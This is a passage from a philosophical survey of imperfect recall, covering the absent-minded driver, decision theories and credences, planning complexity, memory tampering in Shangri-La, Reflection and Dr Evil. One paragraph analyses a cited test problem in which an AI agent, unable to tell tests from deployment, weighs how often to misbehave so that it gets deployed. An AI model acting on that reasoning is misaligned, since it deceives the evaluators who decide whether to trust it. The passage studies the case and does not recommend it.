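In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), the same three game theorists deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, but knows that whatever reasoning persuades him at this exit would also persuade him at the other. So he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as settled and ask only whether he can do better at this one.

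Suppose, then, that he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. If he leaves the highway, he expects

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\times 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

If he drives on, he expects

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Driving on gains him 2 if he is at the first exit and loses him 3 if he is at the second, but he reaches the second only two thirds as often, so the gain and the loss balance. They must balance, because otherwise he could have improved the plan while still in the bar by changing $p$ slightly.

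On this view, the calculation that recommended 1/3 wrongly assumed that the driver would use 1/3 from now on but had used 2/3 at any exit he had already passed. He cannot tell the exits apart, so if he revises his plan at this exit, he would also have revised it at any earlier one.

Piccione and Rubinstein knew of this solution. In their original paper, they prove that the best advance plan always passes the one-choice test, in every decision problem with imperfect recall, and they thank Aumann for discussions that helped shape that part. They also call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they deny that holding the other choice fixed is the only correct way to think at an exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a driver should assume that his present action is no evidence of what he will do in identical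 circumstances a few miles later. Their critics had dismissed control over the later choice as a mysterious psychic process, and Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the critics' assumption is just as mysterious.

They also think the puzzle is strongest when the driver has no random device. His best plan is then to drive on at both exits, so any exit he reaches is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now looks worth 2, whereas driving on is worth 1. But if he is someone who leaves, he can't have passed an exit already, so this must be the first and he should drive on. The one-choice test doesn't settle what he should do, because neither action passes it.

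In another variant, a program works out the rational value of $p$ at each exit and asks the driver to confirm it. If he declines, a replacement program takes over for the rest of the trip, using a different value that he knows in advance. Suppose the first program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement would use 1/3. A driver who thinks he confirmed the answer at any earlier exit should now decline, by the calculation that gave 9/5 against 8/5. The objection that he controls only one choice doesn't apply here, because he controls both. However, a driver disposed to decline would see the question only once, at the first exit, where 2/3 is the better value. He therefore has a reason to decline only if he isn't disposed to do so. This supports Piccione and Rubinstein's claim that the standard description of the problem omits what the driver may assume about his own earlier decisions. Declining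 is still not a good policy, since a driver who always declines averages 1.

A more practical weakness of the one-choice test is that bad plans can pass it. Suppose someone chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. She gets 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times and 0 otherwise. Going left twice passes the test, because changing either choice alone would reduce her payoff to 0. Piccione and Rubinstein use a case with this structure to show that improving one decision at a time may not lead to the best plan when memory fails, though it would with perfect recall.

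Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver should deliberate at the exit, when he could remember the plan, or work it out again from the beginning, and carry it out. Dai calls this kind of approach updateless decision theory. It gives the right answer with or without a random device, and it never uses the probability that the driver is at the first exit. A comment on the post objects that this is unsatisfying as an account of belief, because the driver can still ask where he is and the theory only covers what he should do.

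### Matching credences to rules of choice

The driver's two ways of reasoning at the exit correspond to the two main theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, so a causal driver holds his choice at the other exit fixed. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that he has done it. An evidential driver therefore treats his choice of $p$ as evidence about what he does at both exits, including one he may already have passed.

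Either theory can be combined with either way of assigning credence. The thirder's credence in being at the first exit is $1/(1+p)$. A halfer assigns each complete trip the probability it had when the driver was in the bar and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip, which gives $1 - p/2$. With $p = 2/3$, the thirder's credence is 3/5 and the halfer's is 2/3. The table shows where each combination settles if the driver's credence must fit the policy under consideration.

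| Credence | Causal driver | Evidential driver |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | $p = 2/3$, worth 1.333 | $p \approx 0.53$, worth 1.275 |
| Halfer | $p \approx 0.74$, worth 1.316 | $p = 2/3$, worth 1.333 |

The causal halfer overvalues driving on because he gives too little weight to the second exit. At $p = 2/3$, he values driving on at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3. The evidential thirder's mistake is to count a trip with two arrivals twice, although it pays only once. The evidential halfer avoids this because he gives the complete trips the same probabilities as he did in the bar, so his expected payoff is still $4p - 3p^2$. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with observing that halfer credences preserve a plan's value in this way.

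The philosopher Rachael Briggs reached the same pairing through Sleeping Beauty in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010). In the thesis version, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The Sunday and waking bets that together cost a halfer £5 however the coin lands work only against a causal halfer, who accepts both. An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bet, because accepting it now is a sign that she accepts it at every waking, which means an even chance of winning £10 or losing £20. Briggs constructs another sure loss for evidential thirders and proves that the two recommended combinations are safe from Dutch books in cases like Beauty's.

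Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the pairing to decision problems with imperfect recall in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) follows them in defining generalized thirding. Under this rule, an agent's credence that she is at a given point is the probability of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to all the points she can't tell apart. The driver's credence in being at the first intersection is therefore $1/(1 + 2/3)$, or 3/5 again. The corresponding rule for halfers is generalized double halving.

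Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers games in which a stronger result holds because the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each waking. In such a game, a causal thirder who maximizes her expected payoff at each waking also maximizes the total she could have expected in advance. A causal halfer may not, because she gives too little weight to the wakings in worlds that contain many of them. The driver's payoff isn't such a sum, since the value of driving past the first exit depends on what he does at the second, so the one-choice test can only show that the plan is acceptable.

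The evidential half of the pairing is less secure. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) describes a variant in which evidential decision theorists accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument depends on Beauty treating her action as evidence about what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical. She could reject that inference, but an evidential decision theorist would have to explain why her action is evidence only about what she does in exact duplicates of her situation.

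Like Beauty's bets, the driver's decisions test a credence and a rule of choice together. Someone with independent reasons to accept causal decision theory therefore has a reason to be a thirder, but the driver's case doesn't provide those independent reasons. Briggs offers one consideration in the thirder's favour that doesn't depend on payoffs. Irrelevant details, like the fly on Beauty's ceiling, affect the halfer's rule but not the thirder's. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) starts from causal decision theory and looks for self-locating credences that would lead its followers to the best advance policy. It requires the credences to be independent of the payoffs, so one can't choose whatever belief produces the desired action.

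### How hard it is to find the plan

Advising the driver to follow the best advance plan assumes that he can find it. With two exits, this takes a line of algebra. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that, in general, finding the best policy for a forgetful agent means maximizing a polynomial like $4p - 3p^2$, but usually in many variables. Conversely, one can turn any problem of maximizing a polynomial over a set of probabilities into a decision problem for a forgetful agent.

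Such polynomials may have many separate peaks. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value, or every policy misses it by at least a fixed small margin, is NP-complete. No known method answers all questions of that type without its running time growing extremely fast in the worst cases. The result builds on 1992 work by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, who also studied games in which a forgetful player faces an opponent. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), they proved that finding the best result such a player can guarantee with definite actions is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. These results also apply to teams. Bridge partners who share an aim but can't see each other's cards are like a single player who forgets one hand when she plays the other.

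Passing the one-choice test is much easier. Tewolde and colleagues call a policy that passes it a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory. Suppose the driver at the exit subtracts the value of leaving from the value of driving on, then multiplies the difference by the expected number of arrivals. He gets $4 - 6p$, which is the slope of the expected payoff he was trying to maximize in the bar. A causal thirder who keeps adjusting his policy in the direction he finds attractive therefore moves towards a better plan, even if he never considers the plan as a whole. Algorithms can do the same with a reasonable amount of computation.

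The driver may settle on a policy that is only locally best. One family of test problems in the paper involves an AI agent that can't distinguish a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and its developers never deploy it. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. Suppose there are at most two tests, each of which takes place with probability 4/5 if the agent gets that far. Always misbehaving has an expected payoff of 2. If the agent considers behaving well just once, with its other choices fixed, it expects only $\frac{4}{5}\times 2 + \frac{1}{5}\times 1 = 1.8$, so it has no reason to change. But behaving well about 55% of the time would have an expected payoff of about 2.43.

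Tewolde and colleagues ran several algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of decision points. One family of problems involves searching for suitable people, such as blood donors, while forgetting everyone found unsuitable, so the searcher may pick the same person twice. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. Methods that look for a CDT equilibrium could handle far larger problems. The most successful were forms of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. They matched the best value that any method found on 70% to 74% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent. In the paper's tabulated results, the equilibrium-seeking methods also reached the best possible value wherever Gurobi had established it. This is encouraging for problems of moderate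 size but weak evidence about the large ones, because nobody knows their best values. The paper also gives an example in which both gradient descent and regret matching stop at a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

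## The road to Shangri-La and the replaced memory

In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Arntzenius describes a traveller who has to allow for a false memory rather than a missing one, as Beauty and the driver do. An ancient law lets people enter the city of Shangri-La only if, once inside, they no longer know which way they came. To satisfy it, the traveller and the city's guardians agree on a plan. The guardians toss a fair coin and send her by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the mountains, they never alter her memory of the journey. If she goes by the sea, they replace that memory with one of travelling by the mountains as she enters the city. She knows the whole plan in advance.

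Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller's credence that she goes by the mountains is 1/2 before the toss and 1 on the road, where she can see them. Arntzenius thinks it should fall back to 1/2 when she enters the city. She remembers the mountains, but she knows that she would have the same memory if she had come by the sea, so her only relevant evidence is that the coin was fair.

This traveller's memory is accurate, and nobody has tampered with it or will. She has lost only her trust in it. She still knows who she is, where she is and, unlike Beauty, what day it is.

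### The fall from certainty

When her credence falls to 1/2, she violates conditionalization, which can never lower a credence of 1. The violation remains even if nobody should be completely certain of anything. If her credence is 0.999 while she is on the road, because the mountains might be painted scenery, conditionalizing on what she finds in the city leaves it at 0.999, since she would find the same thing whichever way she had come.

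The fall also violates Reflection. On the mountain road she can foresee that her credence will soon be 1/2, so under Reflection it should already be 1/2 while she is looking at the mountains. Before the toss there is no conflict, because her credence is 1/2 and she expects it to be 1/2 in the city.

A defender of conditionalization might suspect that the traveller learns something at the gate that the story leaves out. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell studied when a change of credence can be represented as conditionalization within a larger set of possibilities. *Superconditioning* (2024) extends their work to people who may end up with any of several new credences, and shows that such a representation exists exactly when the change satisfies a generalized form of Reflection. The traveller's credence on the road is 1 and the only later credence she expects is 1/2, so her change can't satisfy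 this condition, however fully we describe what she learns at the gate.

Van Fraassen suggested to Arntzenius in conversation that the traveller should violate conditionalization but not Reflection, because her credence should become completely vague when she arrives. Arntzenius replies with two travellers in a car. One never looks out of the window, and her credence is 1/2 throughout, because the guardians' device doesn't work on people who never look. The other looks out. In the city both know only that a fair coin decided the route, and it would be odd if the second had to have a vague credence just because she had looked out of the window. The comparison works well against van Fraassen. It is less effective against someone who thinks that the second traveller's look at the mountains still counts as evidence, because the comparison depends on the assumption that the look doesn't count.

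### Unreliable tampering

Suppose the device replaces a sea traveller's memory only with probability $t$, and otherwise leaves her with her memory of the sea. The probability that she goes by the mountains and remembers them is 1/2. The probability that she goes by the sea and seems to remember the mountains is $t/2$. If she finds herself with a mountain memory, her credence that it is genuine should be

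$$P(\text{mountains} \mid \text{mountain memory}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + t/2} = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

With $t = 1$ this is 1/2, as in the original story. It rises to about 0.91 with $t = 0.1$ and about 0.99 with $t = 0.01$. The calculation is prior-based updating, and it treats the traveller's memory like a reading from an instrument that sometimes fails. Before the toss, her expected credence on arrival is 1/2 for any $t$, because she will have a mountain memory with probability $(1+t)/2$ and will otherwise know that she came by the sea.

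Arntzenius mentions in a note that the case also generalizes to unreliable devices at the end of both roads. If the device gives mountain travellers a memory of the sea with probability $s$, credence in the mountains given a mountain memory is

$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+t}$$

When $s$ and $t$ are both 0.1, this is 0.9. When they are both 1/2, the memory is worthless and her credence is 1/2. When they are both 1, every traveller has a false memory, but she can work out her route with certainty, since a memory of the mountains proves that she came by the sea. So a false memory can be excellent evidence if she knows how the guardians produce it. (A false memory might also give itself away by contradicting something she could prove, but the guardians' memories are seamless.)

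All these calculations assume that the traveller's evidence in the city is that she *seems to remember* the mountains. If her evidence still includes what she saw on the road, the formula doesn't apply and her credence should be 1 whatever the value of $t$.

### Whether the past can still be evidence

In *Memory, Belief and Time* (2015), Brian Weatherson defends the idea that facts about the past can remain part of a person's evidence. He calls the opposing view temporally local, because it makes a person's evidence depend only on how she is now. He holds that if someone learned years ago who won a baseball championship, and has remembered it ever since, her evidence today is the result itself, so she doesn't have to infer it from seeming to remember it.

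Weatherson grants that the case of the traveller, whom he calls Hugh, appears to support the local view. Suppose Hugh wears a hidden camera on the mountain road, and his friend Laurie watches the pictures far away, where the guardians can't reach her. That evening Laurie should be sure that Hugh went by the mountains, while Hugh, according to most philosophers, should not. If what each of them saw were still part of their evidence, it would be hard to see why they should differ. The local view easily explains the difference, because each has only an apparent memory as evidence, and only Hugh has been told that his might be fake.

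Weatherson's counterexample is a more elaborate version of Shangri-La. At the foot of the paths, attendants make each traveller choose between two yeast extracts, Vegemite and Marmite. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains and keep their memories. The priests dislike those who choose Marmite and toss a coin to decide their path. If they go by the sea, the priests replace their memories of both the journey and the choice, so that they seem to remember always having preferred Vegemite. Sati chose Vegemite. Joe chose Marmite, went by the sea and now has memories just like hers. When Sati learns of this arrangement in the city, she says she is glad that she likes Vegemite.

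On the local view, Sati and Joe have the same evidence and should have the same credences. Weatherson finds this implausible, because Joe shouldn't be confident that he chose Vegemite, whereas Sati remembers that she did. She has learned that she would have false memories if her upbringing and a coin toss had gone differently. But this gives her no reason to think that they did, any more than the bare possibility of being a brain in a vat does.

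How convincing this is may depend on how many people choose Marmite. Suppose a proportion $q$ of travellers do, and that someone with Vegemite memories has nothing but her present state and that proportion to go on. The probability that her memories are genuine is then

$$\frac{1-q}{(1-q)+q/2}$$

If one traveller in ten chooses Marmite, this is about 0.95, and it is easy to agree that Sati can trust her memory. If 99 in 100 do, it is about 0.02. The city then contains about fifty people with fake Vegemite memories for every person with real ones, and it is harder to accept that Sati may ignore them. Weatherson would reply that Sati's knowledge of what she chose is what makes it improbable that the priests tampered with her, so one can't use the probability of tampering to decide whether she has that knowledge.

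Weatherson also has arguments against the local view that don't involve priests. One version of the view requires a person to have some reason to think her memory reliable before she trusts it. But such a reason could only come from her memory's past record, which she would have to remember. Another version lets her trust an apparent memory unless she has a reason for doubt. This avoids the regress, but Weatherson objects that it gives a strange account of mathematics. Someone who uses a remembered theorem in a proof would be relying partly on the fact that she seems to remember it, which is a fact about her own mind, so her result would no longer rest on reasoning alone.

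People who were misled from the start are a problem for Weatherson's own view. He imagines a double of himself whose hacked web browser showed him the wrong baseball result. The double has believed it ever since but has forgotten where he read it. His evidence can't be the result, which is false, or the web page, which he has forgotten. That seems to leave only his apparent memory. So Weatherson has to allow that present appearances are sometimes a person's evidence, and the same would presumably be true of a sea traveller with a false memory.

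Still, Weatherson agrees with Arntzenius that Hugh can't know that he came by the mountains. He thinks past knowledge remains evidence only while a person has no good reason to distrust her memory. Hugh, unlike Sati, has such a reason, because a different coin toss would have given him a false memory. The sea traveller can't know her route either, since the guardians have removed what she knew. Weatherson admits, however, that he can't fully explain why the doubt should matter to Hugh. If memory supplied evidence, as a witness does, a reason to think it unreliable would weaken that evidence. But on his view memory only *preserves* evidence, and Hugh's has preserved it perfectly.

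### Remaining certain of the mountains

Schwarz avoids the puzzle by denying that the mountain traveller has to give up her certainty. Schwarz (2008), in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, agrees that her present evidence doesn't favour either route and that she shouldn't *infer* from her memories that she came by the mountains. But she was already certain of it when she reached the gate, and nothing she finds in the city bears on the question. People shouldn't radically change their minds without relevant evidence, so in his view it is at least not irrational for her to stay certain. (The guardians' plan would then fail to satisfy the law half the time.)

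Schwarz supports this with two imaginary robots that collect tennis balls. Each has a register of the positions of balls and baskets. The Conservative robot keeps an entry until it gets evidence against that entry. The Cartesian robot rewrites its whole register at every moment from what its sensors detect, so when it turns from a basket to pick up a ball, it loses track of the basket. The Conservative robot will clearly collect more balls, and Schwarz doesn't think this is because the task rewards irrationality. He concludes that what one should believe can depend on evidence one no longer has.

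A commenter on the post asks why the entries in the Conservative robot's register aren't *present* evidence. If they are, the robot does better only because it has more present evidence than its rival, and the example doesn't help Schwarz. The robot also has no reason to suspect that anyone has altered its register, whereas the traveller has been told that someone might alter her memory.

The sea traveller is a harder test for Schwarz. On the road she was certain that she was travelling by sea, and if earlier evidence counts, it still supports that belief. Suppose the guardians replace only her images of the journey and leave her certainty intact. She should then enter the city certain that she came by sea, although she vividly remembers the mountains. If they replace her certainty as well, she will be certain that she came through the mountains, but not because she reasoned to that conclusion.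 A rule of keeping whatever certainty one finds would then work for the mountain traveller but mislead the sea traveller.

One can compare the two policies before the toss by making the penalty for a credence the square of its distance from the truth. A traveller who will be certain she came by the mountains, however the coin lands, faces a penalty of 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, so her expected penalty is 1/2. A traveller who will return to a credence of 1/2 faces a penalty of 1/4 either way. Before the toss, she should therefore prefer the second policy.

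Schwarz could reply that his principle is to leave one's opinions alone unless there is evidence against them, not to trust whatever certainty one finds. The mountain traveller can follow this principle, but the sea traveller can't, because the guardians have changed her opinion for her. This reply is consistent, and it is a good defence of a mountain traveller who is accused of a mistake for staying certain. It is less useful as advice, since a traveller who wonders in the city what to believe can't tell which of the two she is.

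### When conditionalization applies

According to Michael Rescorla, the mountain traveller doesn't break the rule of conditionalization even if her credence falls to 1/2. In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, he argues that most statements of the rule leave out a condition about what causes a person's credences to change.

His argument starts with an example that involves no memory loss. Someone thinks that a vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4 and some other colour with probability 1/2. If the vase is green, there is an even chance that it is valuable, and otherwise it is certainly worthless. She then glimpses it in dim light and becomes certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. If she conditionalizes on "blue or green", the strongest claim of which she has become certain, her credence that the vase is valuable will be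 1/4. But it should be almost 1/2, because the glimpse also made green far more probable than blue.

Rescorla therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet two conditions. The person becomes certain of one possibility from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case, each of which she gave some credence beforehand, and this shift causes all her other changes of credence. In those cases, her new credences should equal her old ones conditional on that possibility.

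The rule doesn't apply to the mountain traveller's fall to 1/2, which comes partly from *losing* a certainty. It also doesn't apply to the sea traveller, whose credences the guardians alter directly and who gave no credence to the mountain route while travelling. If the mountain traveller stays certain of her route and only gains the certainty that she has arrived, the rule applies and she obeys it. Rescorla's version is therefore compatible with both Arntzenius's answer and Schwarz's.

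It is also compatible with worse answers. If the traveller's credence dropped to 0.2 for no reason, the rule would still not apply, because no new certainty would have caused the drop. Rescorla accepts that people who lose memories, or fear that they might, need further rules, and he cites attempts by Meacham and Titelbaum to supply them. He shows that Shangri-La isn't a counterexample to conditionalization, but he leaves open what the traveller should believe.

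### Reflection with a correction

Restricting Reflection is not enough, because a person who expects to forget something still has to decide what to make of her future opinions. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) first proves that a person should obey the original principle if she is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that the evidence she updates on will be true. The proof relies on the laws of probability and some idealizing assumptions, such as that the person knows her own credences perfectly.

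Few people can be certain of all that, so Briggs adds a correction. Let $P_0$ be a person's present credence function and $P_1$ her later one. Then

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which she expects a later credence of $r$ to exceed the credence she would reach by conditionalizing on her later evidence. It is negative if she expects the later credence to be too low. Briggs calls the principle Distorted Reflection.

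In an example from the philosopher William Talbott, a woman is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. She will remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. Conditionalizing would have kept her credence at 1, so $D_r$ is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, and her credence now that she is eating spaghetti should be $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$.

The traveller on the mountain road can make the same correction. She expects a later credence of $1/(1+t)$, so

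$$D_r = \frac{1}{1+t} - 1 = -\frac{t}{1+t}$$

If the device always works, the correction is 1/2, which raises her credence from 1/2 back to 1. If it works one time in ten, the correction is only about 0.09, so plain Reflection is nearly right when tampering is rare.

The principle also covers future opinions that deserve only partial trust. In one of Briggs's examples, an eloquent magician will report the result of a coin toss and persuade the listener to be certain of whatever he says. The listener thinks it 90% likely that he knows the result, and that otherwise he is guessing. A report of heads would justify a credence of 0.95, since half his guesses are right. So if she learns now that she will be certain of heads, she should subtract 0.05 from that future credence of 1 and adopt a credence of 0.95. But she makes no correction for doubts that she expects to be justified. Briggs accepts,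 for example, that a scientist who knows she will soon have good evidence against her discovery should lose confidence in it at once.

Distorted Reflection follows from the definition of $D_r$ and the laws of probability, so it can't determine how far anyone should trust her future self. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a difficult calculation into easier ones. Distorted Reflection covers only the traveller's view from the road. Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking principle, equally strong and similar in form, to van Fraassen's forward-looking one. A traveller in the city would find it hard to use any principle about her earlier credences, since she would seem to remember being certain that she was travelling by the mountains, whichever way she came.

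### Sure losses

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book. David Lewis had already devised a similar argument for conditionalization, and the traveller's case is a simple example. Before the toss she makes an even bet of £2.50 that she will go by the mountains. If she does, she pays a bookmaker on the road £10 for a ticket that pays £10 if she is going by the mountains. She is certain that she is, so she considers the price fair. In the city her credence is 1/2, so she sells the ticket back for £5, losing £5 on the ticket after winning £2.50 on the first bet. If she goes by the sea, she buys no ticket and loses the first bet, so she ends up £2.50 worse off on either route.

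The bookmaker can do this only because he remembers which way she went. If he had to make the same offers to everyone in the city, he couldn't guarantee a profit, since the travellers' credences there are the same as they were before the toss. The traveller also has to overlook that only people who came by the mountains have a ticket to sell. Her loss therefore measures the information she had on the road and can't use in the city. It gives her a reason to write things down, if the guardians let her, but it doesn't prove that she is reasoning badly with the information she has left.

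Briggs is less forgiving of failures to conditionalize, which she regards as real incoherence over time, though sometimes unavoidable. She thinks the argument for Reflection is different because it exposes only what she calls self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't has beliefs that can't all be true. Someone who believes that she *has* two such beliefs must also be wrong about something, but her belief about herself could be true and can be supposed without contradiction.

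David Christensen applies this to bets with the example of LSQ, a drug that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who is now sure she can't fly will toss a coin to decide whether to take it. She promises a bookmaker £100 if she takes the drug and can fly, and charges nothing for the promise. She also bets £49.50 at even odds that she will soon have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. If she takes the drug, she wins this side bet, but she then pays the bookmaker £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if she can fly. The ticket's payout would only cancel the £100 she promised, and if she can't fly, neither payment is due. She therefore loses £49.50 overall, which is also what she loses on the side bet if she doesn't take the drug.

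To avoid the Dutch book by obeying Reflection, she would have to believe now that if she is going to take the drug, she can almost certainly fly. That would be absurd. Briggs proposes a test for whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence. One takes the bets that a person's actual credences lead her to accept and asks how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which she had different credences. If she is incoherent, the bets lose in all of them. Suppose the woman doesn't take the drug. She never buys the £99 ticket, and the bets she did make would have won her £49.50 if she had taken the drug and been unable to fly. So the Dutch book shows only that she suspects, correctly, that she may soon believe something silly.

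Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a more practical flaw. The bookmaker has to be infallible about whether the woman's credence in flying has become 0.99. If she takes the drug and he wrongly thinks she hasn't, he won't offer her the last ticket and she will finish £49.50 ahead. He can't rely on her to tell him, since people make mistakes about their own credences. Rescorla concludes that someone who violates Reflection but conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability faces no sure loss. But Briggs's explanation seems to go deeper, because it would still work if the bookmaker had a perfect brain scanner.

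It may be unreasonable to bring about a bad change of opinion, even if it is reasonable to expect one. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection but argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates the principle. The woman could decide not to take LSQ. The traveller could have stayed at home, though she may think seeing Shangri-La is worth losing one certainty.

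### Doubting one's own reasoning

LSQ interferes with a person's judgment, whereas the traveller's judgment is sound and only her memory is in doubt. People can also doubt their judgment without having taken a drug. In an example Rescorla borrows from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, an eyewitness to a crime identifies John as the culprit, but she has strong evidence that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. She may reasonably think that if her credence in John's guilt is 0.95, the probability of his guilt is lower than that.

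It is less clear what her credence should be instead. In *Bayesianism and Self-Doubt*, Darren Bradley compares suspected impairment to memory loss and proposes that a person whose cognitive powers have deteriorated should return to her earlier credences. Suppose a ship's navigator has credence 1/2 that there is a reef ahead. She works through her charts and becomes almost certain that there is. Then she learns that someone had put a drug in her coffee that impairs arithmetic. On this proposal, she should go back to 1/2. She still has the charts but can't trust the conclusion she drew from them, just as the traveller still has her memory of the mountains but can't trust it.

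But impaired reasoning is often better than none. Suppose navigators who have taken this drug still get the right answer 80% of the time. Her conclusion that there was a reef is then decent evidence of one, and her credence should be 0.8. It should be 1/2 only if the drug made her answers no better than guesses. Likewise, the traveller's formula gives exactly 1/2 only if the device never fails. With $t = 0.1$, returning to 1/2 would disregard a memory that is probably genuine.

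A defender could say that the navigator should return to her earlier credences and then conditionalize on everything she can still rely on, including the fact that a drugged navigator concluded that there was a reef. This gives 0.8 and stops her from going back so far that she forgets about the drug. But this is prior-based updating, and the main difficulty is deciding what she can still rely on. She has to decide that with the same drugged mind whose conclusion about the reef she doubts. She could avoid this by deciding while sober what to believe if she found that she had been drugged, but only for drugs she had thought of in advance.

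## Dr Evil and the copied memory

The traveller in Shangri-La can't trust her memory of the road, but she has no doubt about who she is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Elga describes someone who does come to doubt this. Dr Evil is about to attack the Earth when its defenders send him a message saying that they have made an exact duplicate of him, with all his memories, in an exact duplicate of his surroundings. The duplicate is reading the same message. The defenders will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Dr Evil has no doubt that the message is true. The defenders can't reach the real Dr Evil, so he could ignore the threat if he were sure that he was the real one. But the duplicate also seems to remember a career of villainy and has just as much reason to think himself safe.

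Elga concludes that Dr Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is the duplicate and should surrender. Elga bases this on a principle he calls Indifference, which says that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in states that feel exactly alike. Beauty's two tails awakenings meet this condition, with awakenings in place of copies. Elga doesn't extend the principle to people in different possible worlds, because one world may be far more plausible than another even if both contain people who feel the same.

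### Al, his duplicate and the coin

Elga argues for Indifference with three thought experiments about a man called Al. In Duplication, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and he and the copy wake in states that feel exactly alike. In Toss and Duplication, they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they copy him whichever way it lands. Al's credence that he is Al should therefore be the same in both experiments, so Elga only needs to find it in the second.

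When Al wakes in Toss and Duplication, the coin may have landed heads or tails, and he may be Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the toss has nothing to do with who he is.
3. If he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

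By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al". By the third, "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is then 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

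Elga supports the third claim, the controversial one, with an experiment called Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but they wake only Al if the coin landed heads and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes has exactly the information in the third claim. Elga argues that Al's credence in heads was 10% when he went to sleep and should still be 10%, because he has since neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss.

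### What Coma can establish

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that Al has both lost and gained relevant information. He used to be sure that he was Al, and now he isn't. He has also learned that who he is depends on how the coin landed. Let $a$ be his credence that he is Al when he wakes in Toss and Duplication. If he then learns that he is in Coma, his credence in heads should be

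$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}$$

This equals 10% only if $a = 1/2$. If he starts 90% confident that he is Al, his credence in heads should rise to 1/2, because heads would explain why Al is awake. So Elga's third claim holds only for someone who already treats the two copies equally, and Elga set out to prove that they should be treated equally.

Elga's reason for setting the credence in Coma at 10% makes his argument circular. The reason is that Al has learned nothing relevant to the toss, which is true only if Al already has credence 1/2 in being Al. The argument would not be circular merely because one premise turns out to be equivalent to the conclusion. Someone who hadn't thought about duplicates might find the 10% obvious and infer from it that copies deserve equal credence.

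Azhar and colleagues still accept Indifference as a sensible default for someone who has no reason to favour either copy, and deny only that Al can deduce it, since any value of $a$ is consistent. They also agree that Dr Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. A credence below 1/2 may be enough. If torture would be 100 times as bad for him as surrendering, he should surrender whenever his credence that he is the duplicate is above 1/101.

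Weatherson had already objected to the third claim in 2005 for a different reason, which Azhar and colleagues summarize. He distinguishes risky claims, which people have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertain ones, which they can't assign a precise probability. Before Al goes to sleep, heads is risky. Whether he is Al or the duplicate is uncertain, and in Coma the coin's result depends on which one he is, so heads becomes uncertain too. Weatherson suggests that Al might then have a range of credences instead of a single one. If his credence that he is Al covers everything from 10% to 90%, the formula gives a range for heads from about 1% to 50%. However, a range may not be enough for Dr Evil to decide what to do. If his credence that he is the duplicate extends from well below 1/101 to well above it, some values in the range favour surrender and others favour defiance.

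### The brain built by Friday

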